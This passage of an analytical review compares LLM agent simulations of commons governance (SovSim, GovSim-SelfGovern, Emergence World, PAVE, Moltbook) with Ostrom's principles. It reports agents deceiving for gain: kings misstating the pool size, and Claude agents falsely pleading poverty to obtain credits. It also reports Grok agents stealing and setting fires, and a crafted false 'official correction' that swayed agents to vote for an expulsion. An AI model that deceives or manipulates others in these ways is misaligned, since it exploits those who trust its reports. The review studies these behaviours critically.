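| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| o3 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4.1 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
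| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All models (of 55) | 52 | 36 | 15 | 7 |

A pool can survive under a boss because the workers take less to offset the boss's larger share. In GPT-5 groups, the boss took about $30 a round and the workers about $9 each, which left $63, enough to refill the pool. The boss earned about 26 points a round and each worker about 19. If all four had taken $15, each would have earned 20. A survival rate of 100% therefore doesn't rule out one member regularly taking more than three times as much as anyone else.

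Most kings ruined the pool, against their own long-term interest. Suppose the peasants take $12 each, leaving $84. A king who takes it all earns 28 points and ends the game. A king who takes $24 every round earns 23 points each time, or 276 over twelve rounds. The king's prompt gave the formula for the current month's payoff but did not set a goal, and some kings evidently maximised that payoff. The models could generally do the longer calculation. In a separate test, all six that Borah examined chose the more profitable long-term strategy at least 92% of the time.

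The titles "peasant" and "king" do not seem to explain the kings' behaviour. When Borah called the agents "Agent A" and "Agent D" instead, GPT-4o groups still survived every run and GPT-4o-mini groups still collapsed almost at once.

In the six models whose announcements Borah analysed, lying kings misstated the size of the pool in 108 of 115 rounds. Most understated it, which should make peasants take less and leave more for the king. The prompt stated that the announcement need not be true, which may have encouraged the lying. In these models, the lies made payoffs less equal but did not significantly shorten survival compared with an ordinary king.

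Borah's comparison with human players is less reliable. Borah says GPT-4o kings behave most like human kings, based partly on a table that lists human peasants as leaving $13.41 in the pool. That is impossible, because three peasants who can each take at most $30 must leave at least $30. The column seems to show how far below the $30 limit each peasant stayed, since GPT-4o peasants took $12 and are listed at $18.

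Borah also likens the boss's $30 limit to Ostrom's graduated sanctions. A sanction follows an offence, but the program prevents a boss from taking more than $30, so the limit is better described as an imposed harvest rule with perfect enforcement. The limit did help groups survive longer. In the six models of the main comparison, groups with a boss survived 8.2 rounds on average, compared with 4.5 for groups with a king.

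The workers and peasants could not make rules, talk, vote, punish, form an alliance, leave or remove the ruler. They could only choose how much money to take before the ruler moved. Borah lists communication, sanctions and coalitions among the features that SovSim lacks. The collapses therefore show that many models use unchecked power badly, but not that agents would fail to restrain a ruler if they had the means. In the single-ruler version of the law-writing fishery, described in the next section, the ruler also has power over the rules.

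### Voting for a rule and voting for a ruler

When a group votes on a norm, it leaves a written rule that researchers can compare with how much use the resource can sustain. In Gupta and colleagues' village, they can see that full effort was too much for the resource, that later proposals called for less, and whether the villagers complied. This is direct evidence about whether agents can write and revise an operational rule.

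An election gives weaker evidence of that kind. The voters in AgentElect chose among four agendas by candidates whose characters the experimenters had assigned. They may have preferred a quota, a promise of fairness or a well-organised text, and several praised the most detailed plan. Their choices show that they can recognise a cooperative programme, but the candidates had written it. Switching the agendas between candidates would at least have shown whether votes followed the plan or the candidate's record.

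Unlike a vote on a norm's wording, an election can hold leaders to account. If a group removed a leader after a false report, it would be using a power that the irrigators of Valencia had over unfair syndics. Faulkner and colleagues report votes by the candidates' characters and by month, but do not separate leaders who had reported honestly from those who had not, so this breakdown does not show whether leaders lost votes after false reports.

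Agents in both experiments could not change who had a vote or how the group counted votes. They also had little power to carry out what they chose. After 40 rounds, a DeepSeek-R1 villager in Gupta and colleagues' simulation proposed that everyone contribute part of their earnings to a common pool, according to ability. Ten rounds later, a proposal added penalties and gave villagers 0 and 5 priority for support. But villagers could punish each other only by a fixed amount, and they could not transfer fish to a fund or a hungry neighbour.

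## Groups that write binding laws

The villagers who voted on a fishing policy could ignore it, and the elected leaders who promised fines could not collect them. In GovSim-SelfGovern, the law-writing version of the GovSim fishery, a law that wins a vote becomes part of the program that runs the lake, so the program enforces it.

Rehm (2026) tested it on eight models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Qwen and Mistral in *From Certain Doom to Survival*. A revised version from September 2026, *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, replaces the smaller Mistral model and adds experiments on single votes. The figures below for complete runs come from the earlier version, except for one revised survival result.

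### A round, step by step

Each of the five agents needs 7 tons of fish a round, which Rehm calls the poverty line. Anything an agent catches beyond that goes into a personal account, which it can live on later. A run lasts up to twelve rounds.

1. Harvest: each agent decides how much to catch. The remaining fish then double, as in GovSim.
2. Discussion: the agents talk about what happened and what to do.
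3. Proposal: each agent may propose one law, written in the programming language Python.
4. Trial run: a checker runs the law on a copy of the world. It rejects laws that create or destroy fish, overdraw the common treasury, remove every agent, or set a catch limit so low that someone must starve. The agent has two more tries to fix a rejected law.
5. Vote: the agents read a summary of the law and a preview of its effects in the current round, which names anyone it would remove. A simple majority passes it.
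6. Enforcement: the program runs every law in force, and does so again each round. It checks catches against the limits, applies penalties, handles taxes and removes exiled members. After a period of reflection, any agent below the poverty line leaves the game for good.

One proposed law requires every agent whose last catch exceeded 9 tons to put 1 ton of fish into the treasury. Once a group passes such a law, the program moves the fish every round, so the group needs no tax collector and no agent can refuse.

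### Three lakes

Five agents together need 35 tons a round. They can sustainably catch half the lake's capacity, and Rehm varied that capacity to make survival harder.

The standard lake holds 100 tons throughout and yields 50 tons a round, 15 more than the group needs. The "duress" lake also starts at 100 tons but shrinks to 65 in the early rounds, after which it yields 32.5 tons a round, 2.5 less than the group needs. Everyone can still survive if the group saves 15 tons in each of the first two rounds, because those 30 tons are enough to cover the shortfall in the other ten rounds.

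The "fatal" lake shrinks to 56 tons and yields 28. The shortfall of 7 tons is one agent's food, so the lake can feed only four agents. Early savings can postpone the shortage, but every round at the lower capacity uses up another 7 tons of those savings.

### Survival with and without lawmaking

The main measure is whether a run lasts all twelve rounds without anyone starving. Rehm calls this "intact community survival", though a group that exiles some of its members still counts as intact. A looser measure requires only that at least one agent reach the end. Each model played five runs in each setting, making 40 runs per cell.

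| Lake | Nobody starved, no laws | Nobody starved, with laws | Someone survived, no laws | Someone survived, with laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 45.0% | 72.5% | 67.5% | 82.5% |
| Duress | 5.0% | 5.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| Fatal | 0.0% | 2.5% | 20.0% | 32.5% |

Lawmaking seems to help when fish are plentiful and to do little when they aren't, though even the benefit with plentiful fish is uncertain. In the revised version, intact survival on the standard lake rises from 52.5% to 75.0% with laws, but the gain loses statistical significance after Holm's correction, which sets a stricter standard when a researcher tests several comparisons (adjusted *p* = 0.211). If the other seven models' results did not change between versions, the replacement model had three intact runs out of five without laws and only one with them.

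The gain was also uneven across models. Claude Haiku 4.5 groups benefited most. Without laws, they emptied the standard lake in every run, after fewer than three rounds on average. With laws, four of their five runs were intact. Both Mistral models in the earlier version had no intact runs with or without laws. Their agents mostly starved without having overfished, which a catch limit does not prevent. GPT-5.4 Nano groups improved from four intact runs to five, but they passed no laws in any of the three settings, so the extra intact run is probably due to chance.

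### What the agents proposed and what they passed

Most proposals set catch limits. Rehm also counted "welfare" laws, which move fish between accounts and the treasury, and exile laws, which remove members. One law could do several of these things, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Type of law | Share of 2,236 proposals | Passed | Share of 635 proposals with extended reasoning | Passed with extended reasoning |
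|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catch limit | 85.9% | 19.8% | 88.7% | 48.8% |
| Welfare | 37.0% | 18.7% | 47.4% | 39.2% |
| Exile | 20.6% | 1.7% | 19.2% | 25.4% |
| All laws | 100% | 18.0% | 100% | 46.3% |

Agents evidently thought of exile, since one proposal in five included it. But without extended reasoning, voters passed only 8 of 460 such laws.

Exile laws passed about fifteen times as often with extended reasoning as without it. This comparison exaggerates the effect of reasoning, because Rehm ran the reasoning version only on the fatal lake, where exile was most useful, while the other proposals come from all three lakes. The increase was also concentrated in one company's models. Groups running on the two GPT-5.4 models accounted for 22 of the 31 exile laws that passed. Groups running on the other six models passed 9 of the 91 they voted on, about 10%.

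### Reasoning, a ruler or a reserve

Rehm tried three changes on the fatal lake, one of which was extended reasoning. In another, one agent could enact, without a vote, any law that got through the trial run. In the third, the group started with a treasury of 100 tons, which it could spend only by passing laws. The last column of the table is derived from Rehm's averages over all runs.

| Arrangement on the fatal lake | Nobody starved | Someone survived | Average survivors in runs that anyone survived |
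|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary lawmaking | 2.5% | 32.5% | 1.6 |
| Extended reasoning | 27.5% | 37.5% | 2.1 |
| Single ruler | 15.0% | 30.0% | 1.7 |
| Stocked treasury | 27.5% | 42.5% | 3.7 |

Reasoning and the treasury did equally well by the main measure, but the agents fared differently under them. Groups with extended reasoning that reached the end had about two members left, on a lake that could have fed four. In an extreme case among the later example runs, a Qwen 3.5 122B group passed a law 5–0, and the program removed four agents two rounds later. The run counts as intact because the last agent didn't starve.

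Exile was unnecessary because the treasury held 100 tons, enough to cover a shortfall of 7 tons a round over twelve rounds (84 tons in total). Qwen 3.5 Flash groups kept all five members alive in every run.

Rehm found that a treasury was not enough without a redistribution law. None of the ten treasury runs without one was intact, compared with 7 of the 17 that passed one in the first round. The count of laws by model doesn't quite agree with this, because it lists only four welfare laws across Qwen 3.5 Flash's five intact runs, so at least one of those runs apparently had no such law.

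Some welfare laws were badly written. One group with a treasury passed a law that topped up poor members' accounts without deducting the fish from the treasury. The law passed its trial run because nobody was poor at the time. Whenever someone later needed help, the program would cancel the payment because it created fish out of nothing. On the fatal lake without a stocked treasury, 17 of 40 groups passed welfare laws, and many of these groups tried to share out money that didn't exist.

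Having a single ruler helped only two models, Qwen 3.5 122B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the overall gain was not significant after correction. Ending the vote removes one obstacle to exile, but the ruler still has to think of a law that works.

### Exile as a boundary rule

Törbel's boundary rules, an example of Ostrom's first principle, kept outsiders off the pasture. The agents' exile laws instead adjust the number of users to the size of the lake. This is partly because an agent in the game can't live on less than 7 tons, so the group can't keep lowering quotas.

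The agents had to work out how many members the lake could feed and then decide who should leave. One law written by GPT-5.4 gives the right number for a healthy lake. It divides half the stock in tons by 7 and rounds down, so a stock of 100 tons allows seven members and nobody leaves, while a stock of 56 tons allows four. But if the stock dips to 40 tons for a single round, the formula allows only two members, and the program permanently expels three of the five.

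A proposal by Qwen 3.5 Flash left out regrowth and set the membership limit by dividing the whole stock by 7. With 56 tons in the lake, it would allow eight members, twice as many as the lake can sustain. It would start to expel members from a group of five only when fewer than 35 tons were left.

The laws also used different criteria for choosing who had to leave:

- The GPT-5.4 law removes whoever caught least in the last round.
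- The Qwen 3.5 Flash proposal removes agents by their position in a list.
- A law by a Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent removes the newest members, to "protect the established community". All five agents had joined at the start, so this criterion could not separate them, and the order of the list decided.
- A law by a Mistral Small 4 agent removes anyone who cannot reach the poverty line.

None of these four laws requires an offence. The GPT-5.4 law even protects heavy fishers, since the agent that caught the most is the last to be expelled. All four are better understood as rules about membership than as the harshest step in a scale of sanctions.

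Exile may not be the best response to a single greedy member. *Restitution Over Deterrence* (2026) adds a greedy outsider to a similar fishery, and the outsider drives the stock to zero within two or three rounds. Letting the group vote to immediately return the offender's catch to the lake improved results by a factor of 2.7 to 4.3 across four families of models. Returning the catch after a delay worked less well, as did ejecting the outsider, which prevents further damage but does not replace the fish already taken.

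### Voting on a removal that has not happened yet

The preview shows only what a law will do in the current round, although the vote also covers everything it will do later. GPT-5.4 agents wrote six exile laws that passed while the part that removes members was dormant. Rehm treats this as a flaw in the ballot's design and does not conclude that the agents were hiding anything.

The revised version measures how much the preview matters by having eight models vote on variants of a law that one group had passed. When the stock falls to a set level, this law cuts every catch to the minimum and then removes any agent that still can't reach the poverty line. The votes happened outside the game, so they had no consequences.

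A law that removed the poor agent immediately, with a preview naming it as the victim, received 8.3% of votes in favour. A deferred law that would remove the agent only if the stock fell to 10 tons, with a preview that named nobody, received 54.7%, not far below the 63.0% for a harmless version that protected the agent instead. Adding a true statement of who would be removed if the stock fell that far cut approval of the deferred law to 32.6%.

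Voters on the deferred law read either its code or a summary, and both described the removal. It is also reasonable to worry less about this law, because the stock may never fall to 10 tons. The gap between 8.3% and 54.7% therefore reflects both the missing name and the smaller chance of harm.

A follow-up experiment separated the effects of delay and naming. Without a name, approval was 15.0% for immediate removal and 55.0% for deferred removal. With a name, it was 9.3% and 33.0%. Delay made the larger difference. The name mattered mostly when it was the voter's own. Naming the voter as the future victim cut approval from 53.8% to 15.3%, while naming somebody else cut it only from 56.1% to 50.6%. Much of what looks like concern for an identifiable victim may therefore be self-preservation.

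### Framing and due process

Other ballots proposed a simpler law that immediately removes one named agent. In the fatal version, the lake holds 56 tons for all twelve rounds. The most a group can catch is 28 tons in each of the first eleven rounds and all 56 in the last, for a total of 364. Five agents need 420 tons and four need 336, so the catch can support four agents but not five, which gives the group a strong reason to remove one.

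Rehm varied the scarcity, the victim and a short note at the top of the prompt. The table shows the estimated effect of each change on approval for models without extended reasoning.

| Change to the ballot | Effect on approval (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Fatal scarcity instead of abundance | +50.0 |
| Duress instead of abundance | +17.9 |
| The voter is the one removed | −33.9 |
| Note that praises sacrifice for the group | +22.9 |
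| Note that explains how the lake can collapse | +6.7 |
| Note that removal will severely harm the agent | −9.2 |
| Note that requires due process | −14.6 |
| Note that urges self-interest | −5.0 (not significant) |

Framing most affected votes on the agent's own removal from the fatal lake. Including ballots with extended reasoning, approval was 33.8% with no note, 91.2% with the note about sacrifice and 2.5% with the one about self-interest. The note about sacrifice called hard rules of this kind a virtue and promised that sacrifice would be rewarded, so Rehm treats its effect as an upper limit on what framing can do.

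The due-process note is the study's closest match to Ostrom's graduated sanctions. It permits removal only after a documented violation, public evidence and a warning in an earlier round, and it allows a reformed offender to return. On these ballots nobody had broken a rule, and it was still round 1, so no earlier warning was possible. A voter who followed the note would have rejected every proposal. Yet approval fell only from 50.0% to 22.5% when the victim was someone else, and from 15.0% to 5.0% when the victim was the voter.

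Without a note, extended reasoning made agents more willing to remove a member from the fatal lake, and votes for removal rose from 34 of 70 to 53. With the due-process note, votes for removal fell from 30 to 18, though the models varied so much that this fall could be chance.

On ballots without a note, voters reported an ethical concern in 97.5% of replies, including most of the replies in favour of removal. The ballot had asked about ethical concerns directly, so the high figure is less surprising.

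Votes also depended on information that the agents could not check. Rehm searched for a message that would get Qwen 3.5 Flash agents to vote to expel someone from an abundant lake. The most effective message was presented as an official correction and falsely stated that the lake was failing and that the victim had consented and would be looked after. Approval rose from 3 of 40 votes to 37. In the full game, the program always reports the stock truthfully, which protects the agents from this kind of fraud.

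### Penalties, monitoring and the code interface

In GovSim-SelfGovern, the code interface gives every law the exact size of the stock and each agent's savings, last catch and total catch so far. Agents cannot appoint a guard, pay for an inspection or hide a catch. Monitoring is therefore built into the environment, and the agents have no reason to legislate about it.

The program also largely determines the penalties. When a group passes a catch limit, the program by default takes back everything an agent catches above it. An agent that lands 14 tons under a 10-ton limit loses the extra 4. The group can lower this penalty rate but cannot raise it above 100%. Because the program catches every offender, taking back the full excess is enough to remove any gain from cheating.

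Rehm's appendices describe no penalty that rises with repeated offences. The classification of laws has no category for penalties, so a law that changed only the penalty rate would presumably fall under "other", which accounts for 38 of the 2,236 proposals made without extended reasoning. One Claude Sonnet 4.5 group passed a progressive tax, but its rates rise with wealth rather than with repeated offences.

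The lack of graduated sanctions is weak evidence of what agents would choose. The interface keeps no record of past violations, so a law can't simply punish a second offence more heavily. Agents could get around this by remembering the offender and passing a new law against it, or by fining its account, but they seem to have little reason to, because confiscation is already complete and automatic.

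The agents wrote the content of the operational rules: how much each may catch, how the limit changes with the stock, who pays into the treasury and who gets help. They also wrote the conditions for exile, which have wider effects than the other laws because expelling a member changes who votes next time, a constitutional matter in Ostrom's scheme. The agents could not set up a court. The list of things a law may alter included each agent's membership, which showed them that exile was possible.

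GovSim-SelfGovern is good evidence that agents can write and pass working rules when they are given a legislature. It doesn't test whether they would give up anything of their own to enforce those rules, since enforcement always happens and requires nothing from them.

### Three other lawmaking systems

Three systems from 2025 also have language models make laws, but each has a weaker link between the people bound by a rule, the vote and the consequences.

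In *NomicLaw*, Hota and Jokinen (2025) gave groups of agents short legal dilemmas about AI. In each of five rounds, every agent proposed a rule, justified it and voted for one proposal, possibly its own. A winning proposal earned 10 points. Agents running on ten different models chose a winner in 90 of 120 rounds and usually voted for someone else's rule, while agents in groups of identical agents voted for their own much more often. The winning rule had no effect on what anyone could do afterwards, so the agents were competing to be persuasive and a bad rule did them no harm.

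*Law in Silico* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) simulates a company that tries to maximise its profit at the expense of three labourers, who can negotiate, strike or sue. A separate legislature, also run by a language model, reviews the lawsuits and writes new laws, which other model-run modules enforce by judging cases and setting penalties. When the legislature closed one loophole, the company moved on to another, but the labourers' average welfare score was still higher with law (67.5) than without it (58.8). The labourers could prompt new legislation by suing, but neither they nor the company voted on it.

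*Democracy-in-Silico* (Srinivasan and Patapati, 2025) simulated a small state with four legislators, a prime minister and ten citizens, all with detailed and often traumatic life stories. The experimenters chose the electoral system and the constitution. Adding a charter of principles and a mediator cut the average score for power-seeking from 1.85 to 0.45. But a program calculated that score by scanning speeches, bills and media reports for suspicious language, and the charter's principles went directly into the prompts of the legislators and the prime minister. The lower score may therefore partly reflect a change in their wording.

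| System | Who writes the rules | Who ratifies them | What happens once a rule passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GovSim-SelfGovern | The fishers | A majority of the fishers | The program executes it every round |
| NomicLaw | The agents | The agents, by vote | The proposer scores points |
| Law in Silico | A separate legislature | Nobody bound by the rules | Model-run judges and enforcers apply it |
| Democracy-in-Silico | Legislators | Legislators, under an imposed constitution | It enters the record as policy, with no code to execute |

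Enforcement can go wrong in Law in Silico, as it can in human institutions, whereas the fishers' laws in GovSim-SelfGovern execute automatically. In one version of Law in Silico, Wang and colleagues gave every ruling or new law that favoured the labourers a 70% chance of being reversed in the company's favour. The labourers then filed about half as many lawsuits as before, and the company filed roughly five times as many.

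## Long-running agent societies

The fishers in GovSim can only fish, talk and, in some versions, make laws. Valencia's irrigators also had families, debts and quarrels that competed with the rules about water. Since 2024, several teams have built simulated worlds where agents live for days with homes, jobs and money, and have many ways to break a rule. Agents also post to one another on a real social network, where conditions are much less controlled.

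An early example was Project Sid (2024), in which the company Altera put large groups of agents into the video game Minecraft. In one experiment, the agents lived under a tax law and a constitution supplied by the experimenters, and could write amendments to the constitution. Agents also reportedly took up specialised jobs and spread a religion. The project ran for only about four hours, or twelve days of game time.

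### A town with a constitution and no working police

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated town that ran for fifteen days of real time. Ten agents lived there, each with a name, a role and memories that lasted from one day to the next. They could visit more than 40 places and use more than 120 tools, for example to send a message, publish a blog post or propose a law.

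An agent dies if its energy reaches zero. Recharging costs credits, and each agent starts with three. It can earn more by presenting its achievements at a regular meeting, where the others vote on who deserves a grant. It can also ask a neighbour for credits, or steal up to ten at a time.

The town is only loosely a commons. Agents compete for grants, but they have no shared resource, like a fish stock, that they can destroy by taking too much. The public buildings come closest, since everyone uses the library and any agent can close it for four hours by setting it on fire. The town can show how agents make rules, watch one another and punish, but not whether they would find a sustainable level of harvesting.

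Emergence AI, the company that built the town, supplied a constitution of five articles. The first lets agents amend the constitution if at least 70% of them vote in favour. The proposer counts as one vote in favour, so a proposal in a town of ten needs six others. The second requires agents to take part in public decisions. The third defines stagnation as a breach of the social contract and requires any claim of progress to be backed by evidence that others can check. A system program run by a language model carries out whatever passes, and it can remove an agent from the town.

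Agents could report crimes at a police station, but the reports had no effect, as Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) explain in *Guardrails Between Agents*. Emergence AI did this deliberately to find out how far agents would obey rules that nobody enforced. To get an offender punished, an agent had to win a vote at the town hall or take revenge itself.

The prompts gave agents reasons to break the rules as well as warnings not to. Each agent had a need for influence, which it could satisfy by writing blog posts or by punching and intimidating others, though the prompt called violence criminal. The role descriptions told Anchor, the conflict mediator, to use "physical confrontations" and Blackbox, the intelligence specialist, to take what it could. Crime in these towns is therefore poor evidence of what agents would do under neutral instructions. Comparing models is more informative because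 the roles and rules were the same in every town.

### Five towns

Akkil and colleagues ran five copies of the town. In four of them, all ten agents ran on a single model: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast or GPT-5-mini. The fifth used a mix of all four models. The crime totals below come from *Emergence World*, Emergence AI's shorter account of the study.

| Town | Agents alive at the end (of 10) | Crimes | Votes | New constitutional articles |
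|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 10 | 0 | 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% in favour | 32 |
| Gemini | 10 | 683 | A moderate number, 55–85% in favour | 12 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | A large number, around 55% in favour | 15 |
| Grok | 0, all dead in about four days | 183 | Few | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0, all dead within seven days | 2 | None, although agents made proposals | 0 |

Each row describes one representative run. Emergence AI ran every configuration several times and reports that the general pattern held while the numbers varied.

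Even for these runs, the published figures don't always agree. The paper's breakdown of crimes by agent in the mixed town adds up to 237, not 352. The paper lists 28 arsons by the agent Flora in one place and 56 in another. It also says the mixed town had the most voting activity, while according to the company, the Claude town did. The large contrasts, such as zero crimes against several hundred, are more reliable than the exact totals.

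Towns that made more laws did not reliably have less crime. Agents in the Gemini and mixed towns added 12 and 15 articles to their constitutions but still committed hundreds of crimes. Crime did not determine survival either. The Gemini and Grok towns both averaged about 46 crimes a day, but all the Gemini agents survived and all the Grok agents died. The GPT-5-mini agents committed almost no crimes but died because they neglected their energy.

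The lack of crime in the Claude town is probably due more to the model than to the 32 articles. Two agents in the mixed town also ran on Claude, and they committed three offences in 8,168 actions (0.04%), even though they lived under different articles and among neighbours who burned down buildings.

Grok agents, by contrast, committed far fewer offences in the mixed town, where offences made up 0.4% of their actions, compared with 4.6% in the Grok town. This drop could have happened without any institution. Akkil and colleagues attribute it to the influence of better-behaved neighbours. Another possible reason is that many crimes in the Grok town were retaliation for earlier ones, and the three Grok agents in the mixed town had fewer neighbours likely to start a chain of retaliation.

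### What the Claude agents put into law

The Claude agents passed twelve measures on the first day, before they had much experience of what could go wrong in the town. Alanya's fishers, by contrast, worked out their rules through years of trial and error.

Akkil and colleagues name only some of the measures. Several resemble monitoring or sanctions, but each also closely resembles something the experimenters had already written.

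| Measure | What it resembles | What the experimenters had already supplied |
|---|---|---|
| A tax on inaction that redistributes credits from "stagnant" agents | A sanction for not contributing | Flora's role tells it to propose taxes and penalties and to make doing nothing expensive |
| A rule that public research claims must be testable | Monitoring of claims | The constitution demands evidence for any claim of progress |
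| A reputation system with trust scores | Monitoring of agents | Each agent's prompt lists its relationships, with a level of trust |
| Rules on accountability for wagers | Possibly a sanction for not paying a debt | Kade's role tells it to bet its resources and make public predictions |

The inaction tax is the clearest example of a sanction, and Flora proposed it almost as instructed. The agents wrote the measure and voted for it, but its purpose came from the prompt.

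It is harder to tell whether these measures became working rules. Akkil and colleagues point out that the constitution only declares what agents should do, and that counting articles does not show whether anyone complied. In the log excerpts they print, the inaction tax and the reputation system each passed with six votes, and the town hall marked them as implemented. The excerpts do not show anyone collecting the tax or losing trust points.

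A measure marked as implemented could have no effect. In the mixed town, the survivors voted to create a new resident called Lux. The town hall recorded the proposal as implemented, and two agents published a welcome letter, but Lux never appeared.

The Claude agents also built few tools to carry out their laws. Agents can write new tools and submit them for approval, but the Claude town added only one, a "phase transition scanner" that agents used six times. It added no tool for calculating trust scores or collecting the tax, though agents could have done either by hand. The final distribution of credits doesn't show whether the tax was collected. It was slightly more equal than in the Gemini town (a Gini coefficient of 0.48 against 0.51, where 0 means perfect equality), but the difference is too small to attribute to a tax.

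The logs record every vote, proposal and tool call, so a researcher could check whether each rule was used. For the tax, the evidence would be an inactive agent paying credits after it passed. For trust scores, it would be someone publishing a score and others treating the agent differently because of it. If no such events occurred, the Claude town had written rules for monitoring and sanctions but did not apply them, as was largely true of the two less successful forest communities in Maharashtra.

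Agents cast 98% of their 332 votes in favour of proposals, even though their prompt told them not to vote for everything. Emergence AI describes this as a "rubber-stamp dynamic". But the rate may exaggerate how much the agents agreed, because a proposal passes automatically once six agents join the proposer, and up to three others may never have voted on it. If all ten agents were alive throughout and the total excludes the proposers' own votes, the roughly 325 votes in favour were enough to pass at most 54 of the 58 proposals.

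### Lying about credits

The Claude town had no crimes but the most verified deception. In a typical message, an agent falsely claimed to have no credits, warned that it would shut down and asked its neighbours to send one. Akkil and colleagues had a language model flag suspicious actions, then compared the claims with each town's record of credits. They confirmed 18 such lies in the Claude town, 7 in the mixed town, 4 in the Grok town and 3 in the Gemini town.

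The ranking is less striking than it looks, because a lie sent to five neighbours counts five times and the totals don't adjust for how long each town lasted. The Grok town lasted only about four days, so its rate was about one lie a day, close to the Claude town's 1.2. The mixed and Gemini towns also had other kinds of confirmed deception, which brought their totals to 12 and 5.

Even so, these lies are the closest thing in the Claude town to the free riding that Ostrom's communities had to control. Agents need credits to survive, and liars get them from neighbours who were willing to help. Each false alarm also gives those neighbours a reason to ignore the next agent that is really about to die.

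Agents could partly check these claims, because each agent's prompt shows every other resident's credit holdings as a rough category. Whether this could expose a particular lie depends on how broad the categories were. Akkil and colleagues do not report that anyone was caught or penalised. It is unclear whether lying was an offence, because they list deception among the prohibited acts in one place but elsewhere describe it as breaking no explicit rule.

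The testability rule covered public research claims, not appeals for money, and it seems to have encouraged some deliberate falsehoods. Another 11 flagged actions in the Claude town came from two declared experiments, in which agents spread claims they knew to be false to see how others would react. Akkil and colleagues say the town's articles on falsifiability rewarded such experiments. They counted the experiments separately because it is debatable whether an openly declared test is a violation.

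All 29 flagged actions in the Claude town, including the experiments, came after the ninth day, so a one-week run would have recorded no crime or deception there.

### Revenge and removal

In the Grok town, agents began punishing each other before they had agreed on any rule to enforce. On the first day, Blackbox punched Anchor, and Anchor hit back within minutes. About an hour later, Flora confronted Anchor, declared that "tax evaders pay first" and stole its credits. The Grok agents never added a tax, or anything else, to their constitution, so Flora was enforcing a personal policy. Anchor responded by threatening Flora.

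Kade, a Claude agent in the mixed town, had a better reason to retaliate. Flora, a Gemini agent in the same town, had burned Kade's home twice and the public library twice. On the tenth day, Kade threatened Flora and then stole from it twice. Those were Kade's only offences in 4,122 actions. They did not stop Flora, which set twelve fires on the twelfth day.

Kade's response is close to costly punishment, since the theft was illegal and could have provoked Flora again. But Kade also gained whatever credits it stole and was avenging damage to its own home. Only the library fires harmed everyone. There is no sign that the group authorised the response or shared its burden.

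Emergence AI describes how one agent, Mira, cast the deciding vote for its own removal and wrote in its diary that this was "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence". Emergence AI does not say which town this happened in. If it was the mixed town, the vote would have removed one of the two main offenders, since Mira committed 102 offences in that town's published run, second only to Flora's 114. But Emergence AI links the removal to a breakdown in governance and relationships, and mentions no charge, earlier warning or smaller penalty. There is therefore little reason to classify it as the last step in a system of graduated sanctions.

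Crime in the mixed town eventually levelled off. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the agents may have developed some internal restraint. A simpler explanation is that few agents were left to commit crimes, since according to Emergence AI, seven of the ten had died by the time crime levelled off.

### When police punish, and when they leave

Emergence World's police never punished anyone, so its runs could not show whether sanctions would have helped. Hyland-Wood and colleagues rebuilt the town with penalties for reported crimes, using only Grok agents. Punishment did not change how offenders behaved afterwards. In one of their studies, sanctioned agents typically committed their next crime about an hour of game time later.

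That study provides little evidence about how agents in general respond to sanctions, because one agent received 54 of the 57 penalties and its prompt encouraged crime. Such an agent is a poor test of Ostrom's idea that small penalties work on people who are willing to obey if others do. The researchers also had an interest in the result, since they designed the enforcement protocol that the paper presents as an alternative to punishment, but they preregistered the study and published their code and data.

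A group also needs to know whether its members will keep obeying the rules when nobody is watching. *PAVE* (Yehia, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) simulates a town with traffic rules. On the first day, a fire breaks out in a café, and the eight agents inside must leave by a route that crosses a red light. Without police, agents running on GPT-4o broke a relevant rule in 81% of their decisions during the fire.

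In another version, two traffic officers stood along the escape route. Agents followed their instructions in 94% of decisions at the supervised intersections, but broke the rules as often as before at the unsupervised café exit.

The next morning the officers had gone, and commuters broke the rules in only 4% to 9% of decisions. But the fire was also out, so they had little reason to run a red light, and rates were almost the same (3% to 8%) on the morning after the fire in the version without officers. The low rates are therefore weak evidence that compliance outlasts enforcement. Yehia and colleagues write in one passage that deterrence persists after enforcement ends, but they write in their results section that it does not.

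The design also makes lasting effects of enforcement hard to detect. Each agent rates how strongly the current situation justifies breaking a rule, and the prompt requires it to comply if the rating is below its personal threshold. The rating does not depend on whether officers were there the day before, so an agent on an ordinary commute will almost always obey, with or without a history of enforcement.

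Behaviour during the fire is better evidence of how agents act away from the police, because they still had a reason to break the rules. They broke them in 5% of decisions made within three squares of an officer and 65% of those made more than twelve squares away. But the experimenters had built in much of this pattern by instructing the model, in its prompt, to estimate a high risk of punishment near an officer and a low risk farther away.

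A stronger test would keep the temptation constant and remove the officers halfway through. It could also compare rules the agents voted for with identical rules supplied by the experimenter. If Ostrom was right about why people obey, compliance should last longer in the groups that chose their rules.

### Warnings on a network for agents

Moltbook, a social network intended only for AI agents, appeared in early 2026. People set up the agents, often using software called OpenClaw, and the agents post and comment in topic communities. They have no common stock to harvest, but they can object when a member posts something dangerous or floods a community with posts.

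Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, analysed 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments from 14,490 accounts. They searched the posts for language that urges action, such as "run", "must" or "how to", and found it in 18.4% of them. They also searched the comments for warnings such as "unsafe" or "don't do this". Replies to posts that urged action were more likely to contain warnings than replies to other posts. Most comments were neutral and few were hostile.

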